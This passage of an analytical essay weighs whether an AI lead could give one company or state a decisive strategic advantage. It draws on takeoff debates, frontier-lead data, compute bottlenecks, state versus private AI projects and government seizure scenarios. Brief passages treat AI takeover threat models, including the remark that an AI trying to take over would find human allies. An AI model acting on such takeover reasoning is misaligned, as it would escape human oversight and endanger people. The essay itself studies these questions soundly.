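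The other conditions concern how well the leader can keep its advantage. Ideas may spread to competitors, or a government may regulate the project or confiscate its gains. But a follower that falls too far behind may no longer understand what it is copying, and AI workers may be less likely than human ones to sell secrets or leave for a competitor. Bostrom thought that even a rival watching the leader closely might need months to switch to a better approach. A reader called Larks, commenting on Grace's summary, asked why a rival with the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another reader replied that the code might be tailored to the leader's computers, and that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing. These delays could last weeks or months, which matters a great deal if m is large.

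Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that even a gradual takeoff could give one project dominance. From historical cases, he estimated that the project would need a lead of 3 years if technology grew 10 times faster than normal, or 0.3 years if it grew 100 times faster. Both leads equal 30 years of ordinary progress, and by that standard the five-year gap in the example above falls far short. A six-month lead would require m = 60, and a four-month lead m = 90. Kokotajlo described his case as an argument by analogy and, at best, one argument among many. He also thought it would fail if leaks became ten times as frequent.

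Thirty years is only a rough guide, because politics can make up for weaker technology. Joshua Fox, commenting on Grace's post, pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that disease had helped the Spaniards and that many local rebels had joined them. Kokotajlo answered years later that an AI trying to take over would also find human allies.

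The American nuclear monopoly shows how hard it can be to turn a lead into dominance. The United States had the most destructive weapon in history four years before any other country, but did not take over the world. Fox thought it could have done so by attacking Soviet cities in the first year and quickly building more bombs. A reader called Lumifer replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities might have led it to overrun the rest of Europe. Katja Grace added that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a small group would have found taking over much harder. If she is right, a state that gets ahead in AI has a better chance of dominating than a company with the same lead, because the state already has an army and a large economy.

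Writers disagree about whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, debates whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive power. In the latter case, several countries could become able to do terrible damage without any of them dominating.

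### Hanson's case against a single winner

All of this assumes that one project can pull away from everyone else. Robin Hanson doubted it, and in late 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about local takeoff, in which one project improves so quickly that it leaves the rest of the world behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange.

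Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools by using each version to build the next. It keeps the main improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying something like this, though Engelbart never claimed he could take over the world. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team built such tools, and in 1968 showed the public the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But the team didn't become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

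Hanson thought effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users, so he didn't think Engelbart had simply missed a few key ideas. He argued that leaks and shared standards narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest because others can copy the leader, and that trade narrows it because suppliers share in a customer's success. He also argued that the gap widens when each win makes the next one easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. Hanson believed that farming and industry had spread their gains more evenly than earlier transitions, mainly because information had become much easier to copy.

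Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's factors but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity, together with advantages that build on earlier wins, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools helped people work but did not change their brains, whereas an AI that improves AI changes the system that makes the improvements.

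So far the industry has fit Hanson's description better. Developers sell access to their models as they develop them, and rivals learn from what they release. But nobody has tested Yudkowsky's point about recursivity, because people still control the research.

In a guest section of Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless its advantage makes up for its small size. He added that such a group usually earns more by selling its technology than by keeping it to itself, and that in wartime it shares with allies. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the world. Another reader objected that the team wouldn't need half the world economy if it could defeat the main armies. Christiano answered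 that governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than to let it seize theirs.

His figure depends heavily on the project's budget. By the same calculation, a project with $100 billion would need a hundredfold gain, and DW (2026) puts American AI companies' spending in the hundreds of billions. His argument about sharing also implies that AI could far outperform humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because its many copies would work for different customers.

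Hanson had called the secrecy of the Manhattan Project a wartime anomaly, and had pointed out that attempts to restrict encryption and supercomputers didn't work for long. Shulman replied in a 2011 online discussion that he thought governments would have far more to gain by keeping human-level AI secret. He conceded that software is easier to steal than a bomb, but argued that even a four-year delay, like the one between the American and Soviet tests, would be very long once an intelligence explosion was under way. At m = 10, four years would amount to 40 years of ordinary progress, more than Kokotajlo's 30. Shulman's reply is strong if AI leads last about as long as nuclear ones did.

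### How long leads last now

Current leads are much shorter. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, and no model since has led for nearly as long. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader has lasted about seven weeks. A seven-week lead is equivalent to 14 weeks of ordinary progress at m = 2 and 16 months at m = 10.

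Chinese developers are further behind than that. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models were behind by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for evaluating AI, tested China's DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind. DW's statement that China went from up to five years behind to just a few months is hard to reconcile with Epoch's maximum of 14 months.

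The gap may be wider in some skills that matter to armed forces. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, performed significantly below the newest frontier models on hacking tasks. The British and American institutes described these results as preliminary.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a country or company can have one without stealing anything. Epoch AI (2026) compared the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May with earlier leaders. On average it was four months behind, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The method is generous to open models because it counts one as having caught up unless the older leader is clearly better after allowing for statistical uncertainty. If the open model must have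 the higher score, the lag is six months. Epoch warns that its estimates may be too low, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best systems.

That last caveat matters most for an intelligence explosion, because a company would probably use its best model for its own research before selling it. The relevant lead is therefore between unreleased systems, which outsiders can't compare. The public figures could understate a leader's advantage by months, or overstate it.

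In Shulman and Armstrong's scenario, the gap between countries matters more than the gap between companies. An American company trying to dominate the world would first have to pull well ahead of other American companies that are only weeks behind. The United States government wouldn't have that problem if it could draw on all of them, and it would lead China by the full seven or eight months. At m = 2, that lead becomes 14 to 16 months of ordinary progress, and at m = 10, about six or seven years. Even seven years is well below 30, so by Kokotajlo's standard today's leads would give dominance only with a far greater speed-up.

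A recent acceleration gives a rough idea of what happens to followers when the frontier speeds up. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the rate of frontier progress nearly doubled in April 2024, from about 8 index points a year to about 15. The average lag of open-weight models behind the frontier only grew from three months to four, although the three-month average covers time both before and after the change. Followers evidently sped up too, as Hanson would expect. But the same lag in months now represents almost twice as large a gap in capability, because the gap is the lag multiplied by the rate of progress.

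### How bottlenecks limit the speed-up

The value of m depends on the parts of research that AI can't speed up. A developer needs chips and time to train a model and run an experiment, however quickly somebody thinks of the experiment. Suppose AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. Then:

m = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI does 80% of the work 20 times faster, research as a whole goes only about four times faster. If half the time is spent waiting for experiments, m can never exceed 2, even if AI does everything else instantly. To reach m = 10, the part that AI can't speed up must take no more than a tenth of the original time. A six-month lead would need m = 60 to meet Kokotajlo's standard, which requires that part to take less than 2% of the original time.

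The gap between the twelvefold productivity that Anthropic's staff reported and METR's 1.9-fold speed-up suggests that such bottlenecks already matter. If both numbers were right and covered the same work, AI would have sped up only about half of the research. They don't cover quite the same work, so this is a rough illustration.

AI researchers could also change the share by choosing better experiments, getting the same answer from smaller ones, or writing software that gets more out of each chip. Any of these would raise m. So anyone who expects a very large speed-up has to believe that AI will find ways around the need for experiments as well as think faster.

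A shortage of computing power would lower m for the leader, but it could also protect the lead that remains. If progress requires huge numbers of chips, a rival that steals the weights can't do much with them unless it has the chips too. American export controls already limit China's access to the most advanced chips. In the theft example, a rival short of chips would advance at only five times the ordinary pace, or at the ordinary pace, and the leader would keep a gap of 15 to 27 months. The same theft would leave no gap if both sides had plenty of chips.

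Military dominance takes longer still, because factories must build a new weapon and soldiers must learn to use it before it can disarm a rival. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union, but it could not have destroyed the Soviet Union with the handful of bombs it had in late 1945. An AI that makes research ten times faster may speed up factory construction and satellite launches much less, so the rival's own intelligence explosion could begin before the leader has its new weapons.

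## What a state can supply that a company cannot

Shulman and Armstrong's scenario opens with a state launching an AI version of the Manhattan Project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made funding a similar crash programme for AGI its top recommendation. The proposal makes most sense if a government can bring something to AI research that companies lack. That was plainly true of the atomic bomb in 1942, but today it is true of only some of the inputs to AI research.

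### Money

The Army Corps of Engineers ran the Manhattan Project from 1942 to 1946, with a design laboratory at Los Alamos, uranium plants at Oak Ridge and plutonium production at Hanford. The project cost $2.2 billion, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to Stine's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The early estimate had been $148 million. In its most expensive year the project took 0.4% of US output. The Apollo programme cost more in total but peaked at the same share.

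Four companies now plan to spend far more than that. Tom's Hardware, adding up their plans after the first-quarter results, reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would put $725 billion into capital projects in 2026. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, worked out what the older programmes' shares would come to in today's economy, which allows a rough comparison:

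| One year's spending | Share of US output | Amount in the 2025 economy |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| Apollo programme, peak year | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| All of NASA, peak year of Apollo | 0.8% | $244 billion |
| Four companies, planned for 2026 | about 2.4% | $725 billion |

The companies' total includes ordinary cloud services and buildings outside the United States, and it is split among four competitors with separate plans. Even if only a third of it went to AI, that third would match NASA's share at the height of the Moon race.

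The federal government could still outspend the four companies. Its yearly budget is about ten times what they plan to invest, and it doesn't have to earn the money back. That would matter a great deal if investors lost confidence in AI and stopped funding it.

But Congress would have to approve the money. According to Stine, congressional leaders gave the War Department in effect a blank cheque in February 1944 while they "remained completely in the dark" about what it was for. The project also looked small because the war had increased federal spending so much that the bomb took only 1% of it. Today the same 0.4% of output would take about 1.7% of federal spending, in peacetime, and Congress would expect to know what the money was for.

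### Chips and electricity

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated for Epoch AI how large a model a national project could train. They assumed that the project would have ample political support and that the US government would start it, pool the private sector's AI chips, and spend the same share of national output as it did on the Manhattan Project or NASA at their peaks. They didn't predict or recommend such a project.

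The estimate of training compute is in FLOP, the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs, and there are two ways to reach it. The first assumes that the government spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware, and that each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. If all the chips then run for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed, using low-precision arithmetic that doubles the speed, they perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The second adds projected chip sales to the AI hardware already in the country, which gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Those would perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days.

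Their main estimate is a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times that of Grok 3, the largest model when they wrote, and 10,000 times that of GPT-4. They thought this would put the United States about two years ahead of the existing trend. Roughly one of those years would come just from pooling everybody's chips under one organisation, which would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power.

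Private spending has since passed the $244 billion that Berg and Ho budgeted for their imaginary project. The four companies plan to spend three times that in 2026. But no company has built anything like the project's single giant cluster, which would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operational AI data centre, at about 0.95 gigawatts, roughly an eighth of what the project would need. American companies together may well have enough chips for a training run of the size Berg and Ho described, but those chips are split among rival companies and several sites.

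A state could therefore add the power to combine companies' chips. The estimate leaves out the cost of doing this, since companies already use the chips to answer paying customers' questions. A government that took them for one training run would have to replace the lost income or accept a fall in private investment.

Berg and Ho also warned that a crisis over Taiwan might persuade a government to start a national project but could cut off the supply of Nvidia's chips. They added that developers usually work up to a much larger model through experiments and trial runs, which take time whatever the budget.

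The government has few chips of its own to contribute. Liu (2026) reports in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who runs the government's main AI programme, has complained about a gap in its AI supercomputing. CNAS, a Washington think tank, had earlier forecast that private companies could pay for very large growth in computing power without government help, and that spending beyond their limits could bring still more. So far, companies have kept raising those limits themselves.

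A state can get electricity to an AI project faster than a company can. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* modelled the returns on data centres and found that they depend more on how quickly the centres get power than on energy prices or tax incentives. Projects wait for permits and grid connections, and governments control much of that process. Berg and Ho noted that power plants of more than three gigawatts have taken about five years to build. They still expected the government to find 7.4 gigawatts without much trouble, because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027 and officials could put the project first in the queue.

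A government can use this advantage without running its own project. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres, which benefited the companies building them.

### Researchers and legal powers

The National Interest (2025) argues that the Manhattan Project's bomb came out of decades of work, which depended on public money for basic science and open exchange with allies, especially Britain. Scientists fleeing fascism in Europe brought much of the knowledge with them. The project could recruit nearly all the people it needed because no company was trying to hire physicists to build a bomb.

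AI companies now employ most of the people who know how to train a frontier model, and pay them far more than government salary scales allow. A state project could hire some of them away or work through their employers. Some would refuse to do military or secret work, and a large share of the field is foreign-born, which makes security clearances slow. Unlike a company, however, a state can decide which foreign researchers may enter the country.

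Only a state can use the force of law. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the US government make suppliers fill its orders before anyone else's. Berg and Ho point out that the Manhattan Project had a similar right, a priority rating called AAA, and that officials used the act more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic. A government can also open federal land to builders and forbid the sale of chips to a rival country. It could use these powers for a private developer as easily as for its own project.

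### Keeping the model from thieves

The best argument for a state role is security, because theft of a model's weights can wipe out a lead and the most dangerous thieves are other states.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights and judges which attackers could manage each one, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced intelligence services. It also defines five levels of defence, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive helped to write the report. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, explains that level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops organised criminals and disloyal staff, and level 5 is for a developer that a foreign state has made its priority target. The speaker added that some researchers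 still kept weights on their own laptops.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in May 2026, describes the attackers at level 5 as institutions with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of public knowledge. A company can't reach level 5 by spending more, because even excellent engineers can't test a defence against methods that only a few intelligence agencies have seen. Those agencies also know which foreign services are trying to get in and whom they have approached. Unlike a company, a state can tap foreign spies' telephones and arrest them.

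The defenders have made some progress since 2024, mostly in written standards and proposals. The new standard gives data-centre builders requirements to work from. Researchers behind the RAND report have proposed, in an essay for the think tank IFP, a national sprint to reach level 5, which implies that nobody had reached it when they wrote. They expect the threat to spread, because AI models will help weaker attackers do what only strong ones could before.

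Meanwhile, the list of things to protect has grown. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) counts 44 ways to steal the ideas that make a model better, such as a new training method. A developer can lock weights inside a few machines, but ideas are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and an employee can pass one on in a short conversation. This also makes it harder for a government to take over a project, because guarding the building and seizing the weights would not give it the knowledge to build the next model.

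*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws the strongest conclusion from this. It says China's Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier laboratory, and treats that as grounds for deep government involvement. Outsiders can't check the claim. It is plausible, since the companies employ thousands of people and would be obvious targets, but those reasons don't make it almost certain.

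States have failed to protect important secrets before, so there is reason to doubt that a state AI project would be leakproof. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes how Army counterintelligence officers watched every Manhattan Project site and vetted the workers. Soviet spies still obtained the design of the bomb. Edward Snowden took documents from the National Security Agency, even though secrecy is central to its work.

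A state would probably still protect the research better than a company alone, but it can provide most of this protection without owning the company. American defence contractors have built secret aircraft for decades with government clearances, inspections and guards while remaining private companies. Security is therefore a strong reason for a state to be closely involved in frontier AI, but a much weaker reason for it to run the research. Either way, the secrecy would slow the research, as John Clark told the Extropians in 1999.

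### Two state programmes from the 1980s

Governments have tried to lead in AI before. In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason from stored knowledge, run many processors at once, and eventually understand speech and translate languages. A new institute borrowed engineers from the big electronics companies, and the ministry spent more than ¥50 billion, about $400 million at the time.

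The engineers built parallel machines that ran logic programs, but hardly anybody wanted them. Ordinary workstations were improving so fast that specialised hardware lost its advantage. The project had also relied on formal logic as the route to intelligence. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

The Japanese plan frightened Washington, and DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which cost about $1 billion over ten years, according to Roland's history of the programme. DARPA promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, Air Force pilots an electronic assistant, and the Navy a system to help manage battles. It expected that pursuing these goals would advance the underlying research, from chips to machine intelligence.

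DARPA's Strategic Computing programme didn't produce a thinking machine. Its driverless vehicle followed roads slowly and had trouble with shadows, and DARPA stopped work on it in the late 1980s. Managers who doubted the AI research cut its funding and moved the programme towards powerful parallel computers. The programme's useful contributions included early research on driverless cars and support for parallel computing.

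Both programmes failed because nobody in the 1980s knew a method that would work, and money couldn't fix that. The Manhattan Project's physicists, by contrast, had good reason to believe a chain reaction was possible. They were unsure how to produce the fuel, so they pursued uranium and plutonium at the same time.

The 1980s are a poor guide to what would happen now, because companies have since found a method that keeps improving with scale. A state that started today could copy it instead of guessing. The government programmes of that decade were also tiny, each taking roughly 0.002% of its country's output in an average year, about one two-hundredth of the Manhattan Project's peak share. They are evidence against the idea that governments can see further ahead than everyone else, but little evidence about what a crash programme could do with a known method.

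Energy technology may offer a better warning. After the oil crises of the 1970s, the US government spent $118 billion (in 2008 dollars) on new energy technology over 35 years. According to Stine, this effort is generally viewed as less successful than the atomic bomb project or the Moon landing because it had several, sometimes conflicting goals and its results had to sell in a market. One government corporation, set up to make synthetic fuel on a large scale, closed in 1986 after oil prices fell.

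### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing to a national AI project in the United States is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025) calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy, which grew partly out of the Manhattan Project, is in charge.

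The order directs the department to join its supercomputers, its laboratories and the government's scientific data into one platform, train AI models for particular sciences, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The department's first list of problems had to cover fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The Department of Energy (2025) gave the aim as doubling the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Faster chip design or better scientific software would help AI research, but the order doesn't call for building a superintelligence or AI that improves AI.

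The order also came without money, and the work depends on what Congress appropriates. FedScoop's *Energy needs 'a lot more' funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* lists $320 million announced in December 2025 and another $293 million for research teams, and quotes the Energy Department's chief of staff, who found it hard to say how much the mission would need in total. By July 2026 other agencies had joined. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports combined commitments of more than $5 billion, including over $1.3 billion from the Defense Department for the next fiscal year. One new task was to use AI agents to design weapons components faster.

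The $5 billion equals about two and a half days of the four big companies' planned capital spending. Congress has been reluctant to add to it. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and the Senate's draft offered roughly $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. The administration had also proposed cutting the budget of the National Science Foundation, which paid for much of the early research behind AI, from $8.8 billion to $4 billion.

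ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* describes projects including a simulation of a fusion device, a system for managing underground heat, and tools for designing enzymes. These may well be good science, but their combined $159 million would be a small training budget for a frontier developer.

Industry has promised Genesis another $2.5 billion, largely as computing power and access to companies' AI models. The government depends on companies for some of the most capable technology Genesis uses, whereas in the Manhattan Project companies such as DuPont built and ran plants to the government's design. Genesis is a state project by the definition used here, because a government directs it, but it does not compete with Anthropic or OpenAI.

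Official language now obscures this difference. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* uses the new term when it says that America is in a race for super intelligence and intends to win it. Readers who take "super intelligence" in Bostrom's sense will think Washington has announced far more than it has.

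In 2024 Situational Awareness predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre and the national security state would become heavily involved around 2026 or 2027. The mood has changed somewhat. Trump has set up a Super Intelligence Force under his intelligence director, with the defence secretary among its members. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says it has 120 days to report on risks and standards, and that it may consider requiring AI laboratories to report security breaches to the government. The force is a committee and has no chips or researchers to train a model.

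### What China's government directs

Many Americans who want a state project point to China's. In 2017 the Chinese government set the goal of making the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in August 2025 it issued an "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry, science and public services. It pays for chip factories, research institutes and computing centres. A state-backed chip fund raised 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, in 2024, and a national AI fund started with 60 billion yuan in 2025.

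Companies do most of the frontier AI work in China, as they do in the United States. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, which paid for its early models. Moonshot raised money from private investors, and Alibaba is a listed company that sells cloud computing. The government can influence these companies without owning them. Companies must register public chatbots with the internet regulator, officials press them to buy Chinese chips, and a 2017 law requires organisations to assist the intelligence services. An American president would have to fight in court for some of the control that Chinese officials can already exercise informally.

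It is much less clear that Beijing is trying to build AGI. Those who think so cite the official summary of an April 2023 Politburo meeting, which called for attention to what translates as "artificial general intelligence". They add that Beijing's city government supports an AGI institute and that DeepSeek's founder has said AGI is his company's goal. Sceptics answer that the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, of the kind now available through chatbots. They also point out that AI Plus sets targets for how widely people use AI but not for reaching superintelligence, and that the state has put far more money into chips than into any single giant model.

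The public evidence favours the sceptics' view of what the Chinese state is doing now. Some of the opposing evidence is weak. For example, *AI-for-Science*, a newsletter from the American advocacy group SCSP, calls the Chinese Academy of Sciences' state-backed model ScienceOne "a warning sign and a call to action", but ScienceOne is a tool for scientists, much like what Genesis is supposed to produce. Still, a secret programme wouldn't appear in public plans. A government that has built up chips, power stations and loyal companies for ordinary economic reasons could change its aim quickly, and might do so at the first clear sign of an American crash programme.

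### The quarrel over the Manhattan Project

In 2026 several writers criticized the comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that it has spread through government speeches, policy debates and the press, and that the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She thinks nuclear analogies help in one respect, by drawing attention to how much power one person can hold. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But the harm from an AI model comes later, when other people misuse it, whereas nobody has ever released an atomic bomb to the public.

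An article in Mint calls the atomic bomb project and frontier AI development "polar opposites", because the US government started the bomb project, oversaw all of it and understood the science. None of this holds for frontier AI. The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues more broadly that people turn to history when they are uncertain and choose stories that end well. He thinks they remember that governments managed the nuclear arms race and that the West won the Cold War, and feel reassured without having learned anything about AI.

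By contrast, Malmgren (2026), in *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project*, expects Genesis to start a scientific revolution and welcomes it as a way to take science away from a complacent establishment. This argument is mainly about ambition and who should control research funding. It does little to show that the government could organise AI research as it organised the building of the atomic bomb.

Stine's 2009 comparison, written with energy policy in mind, offers a more useful test than any of these. She asked whether a programme had a threat that everyone recognised, a concrete goal, and a government customer for the result. The bomb project had all three. With AI, some officials recognise a threat but disagree about what it is. The goal is vague, because no single test will show that a system has reached AGI the way the July 1945 explosion in New Mexico showed that the bomb worked. AI's customers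 are mostly private, which is how companies have been able to pay for its development.

These differences weaken the case that AI needs a Manhattan Project, but scientists may carry on with work they know is dangerous whether a government or a company employs them. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) used Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb to study why scientists kept working on something they thought could destroy humanity. He found that their reasons closely resemble those AI developers give today, and he concludes that if superintelligence is possible, it is "extremely likely" that somebody will build it. One precedent can't support a claim that strong, but it does show that able people may continue even when they understand the danger.

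## How a government could take control of a private project

A government might take control of an advanced AI that it didn't build. The Extropians expected officials to confiscate nanotechnology from any company that made it work, and Brian Tomasik applied similar reasoning to AI in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013). He thought the militaries of powerful countries would have to be very naive to let private AI research continue indefinitely. If the US military wasn't already secretly ahead, he expected it to confiscate the project from Google or Facebook, or at least expected the government to become the company's close partner.

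Taking over an existing project costs much less than organising a new one, but five things have to happen:

1. Officials notice that a company is close to an intelligence explosion.
2. They consider it urgent enough to act on.
3. They have a legal way to take control, or courts let them act without one.
4. They act before the system gives its owner or a foreign rival a decisive lead.
5. The people who know how to run and improve the system keep working.

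If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, all five would have a 33% chance of happening. At 90% a step, the chance would be 59%. Nobody knows the real figures, but someone who finds every step likely may still overestimate the chance of a takeover. If the intelligence explosion is slow enough, though, officials who fail the first time can try again.

### Whether officials would notice and act in time

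In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that intelligence agencies didn't appear to be looking very hard for promising AI projects. He supposed this was because hardly anybody expected superintelligence soon. If prestigious scientists came to think it might be close, he expected the agencies to start watching the relevant groups, and governments could then quickly nationalise any project that made enough progress.

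The agencies are paying attention now, since the director of national intelligence chairs the US government's AI task force. They can easily see that Anthropic and OpenAI matter, but finding out what the companies' unreleased models can do is much harder. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the government, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, it is entirely possible that China's government is stealing model weights from American companies, which would give it fuller access to frontier models than the US government has. If so, China's government might learn of an American breakthrough before the US government did.

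Officials can also know about a technology for years without treating it as urgent. Situational Awareness, by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes the slow start of the atomic bomb project. After Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the government set up a uranium committee, but the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, after waiting months. The full-scale project began in December 1941. If an intelligence explosion made progress ten times faster, a two-year delay would span twenty years of progress at the ordinary pace.

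Aschenbrenner's other example gives more support to the idea that a government would take over. In February 2020 American officials were still playing down COVID, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than a tenth of national output. Governments can evidently move fast once they are frightened. But everyone could see hospitals filling up, whereas a company's research might speed up tenfold without outsiders noticing.

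Tomasik listed three ways private research could escape nationalisation. An AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to anticipate, the developers might keep their work secret until they finished, or they might move to a country where nobody could take the project from them. He thought better surveillance would make secrecy harder, and that other countries might refuse to tolerate a safe haven, much as they try to suppress terrorism.

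A whole project is now too big to hide, but a company can still conceal how good its best model is, so secrecy and sudden improvement pose nearly the same danger. Moving abroad has also become harder, because model weights are easy to carry but chips and power stations are not. A host government would also have the same reasons to seize the project as the American government.

Staff could also obstruct a takeover, because a government can't easily force researchers to keep working. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within days. If a takeover provoked a similar revolt, the government might be able to use the project's model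 but not improve it.

Automation would weaken this protection. Aschenbrenner noted that a company's chief executive might be able to overthrow the government with superintelligence and wouldn't need the staff's help, because AI would be doing most of their work by then. A government that seized the company wouldn't need their help either. Researchers therefore have the most power to resist a takeover before an intelligence explosion, and may have very little once one is well under way.

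### The instruments, from contracts to ownership

Buying from a developer is the weakest way for a government to influence it. The government can write conditions into a contract, but the company can turn the contract down and the government can go to a competitor. Contracts give the government more influence when the company depends on them, or when officials can make the company's other customers choose between it and the government.

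In a voluntary review, a developer lets government testers examine a model before releasing it to the public. Officials learn what the model can do and can warn the company or prepare defences, but they can't forbid the release. The timing is a bigger weakness for an intelligence explosion, because a company could use a model for its own research for months before deciding to release it. The model might already have helped to build its successor before the testers saw it.

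Security clearances give officials some control over a private project's staff. A company that wants classified information or protection from foreign spies has to let the government vet its staff and premises, and courts rarely question a decision to refuse a clearance. If a developer moved its most important research into secure rooms, anyone who lost their clearance would in practice lose their job. Aschenbrenner expected the core researchers to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

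The Defense Production Act is the first instrument on this scale that compels a company to do something. The president can use it to put the government's orders first and to decide how companies allocate scarce materials and facilities. This works well for chips or space in a data centre, because companies already sell both. It is much less clear that the act could force a developer to hand over its model weights, or to train a model without the restrictions it puts in all its other versions.

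Outright ownership is the hardest form of control to achieve. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for what it takes. This could be very expensive for a lab like Google DeepMind, whose research is closely tied to the rest of a company worth trillions of dollars.

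Control without ownership has a better record. In December 1917 President Wilson took over the railways under a law that Congress had passed the year before. The government paid the owners and gave the railways back in 1920. Congress could pass a similar law for AI data centres, but it would have to do so before the emergency or very early in it.

### What forecasters expected in 2024

Aschenbrenner made the boldest forecast of a takeover. He predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would approve trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected the intelligence explosion in 2028 or 2029.

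He thought the government might work with AI companies much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture with AI developers and cloud companies. He didn't expect it to own everything. In a footnote he pointed out that this would be an unusual degree of private involvement for a weapon of mass destruction. Companies help make parts of nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them keep a finished one.

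Aschenbrenner's main reason was security. He doubted that any private company could protect its model weights from Chinese spies once stealing them became a top priority for Beijing, and he thought the discovery of spies inside a developer would probably help trigger the project. But companies can improve security without merging, as defence contractors do when they protect state secrets. His argument for a single organisation depends more on his views that rival companies would otherwise race through the intelligence explosion and that elected governments should command anything so powerful.

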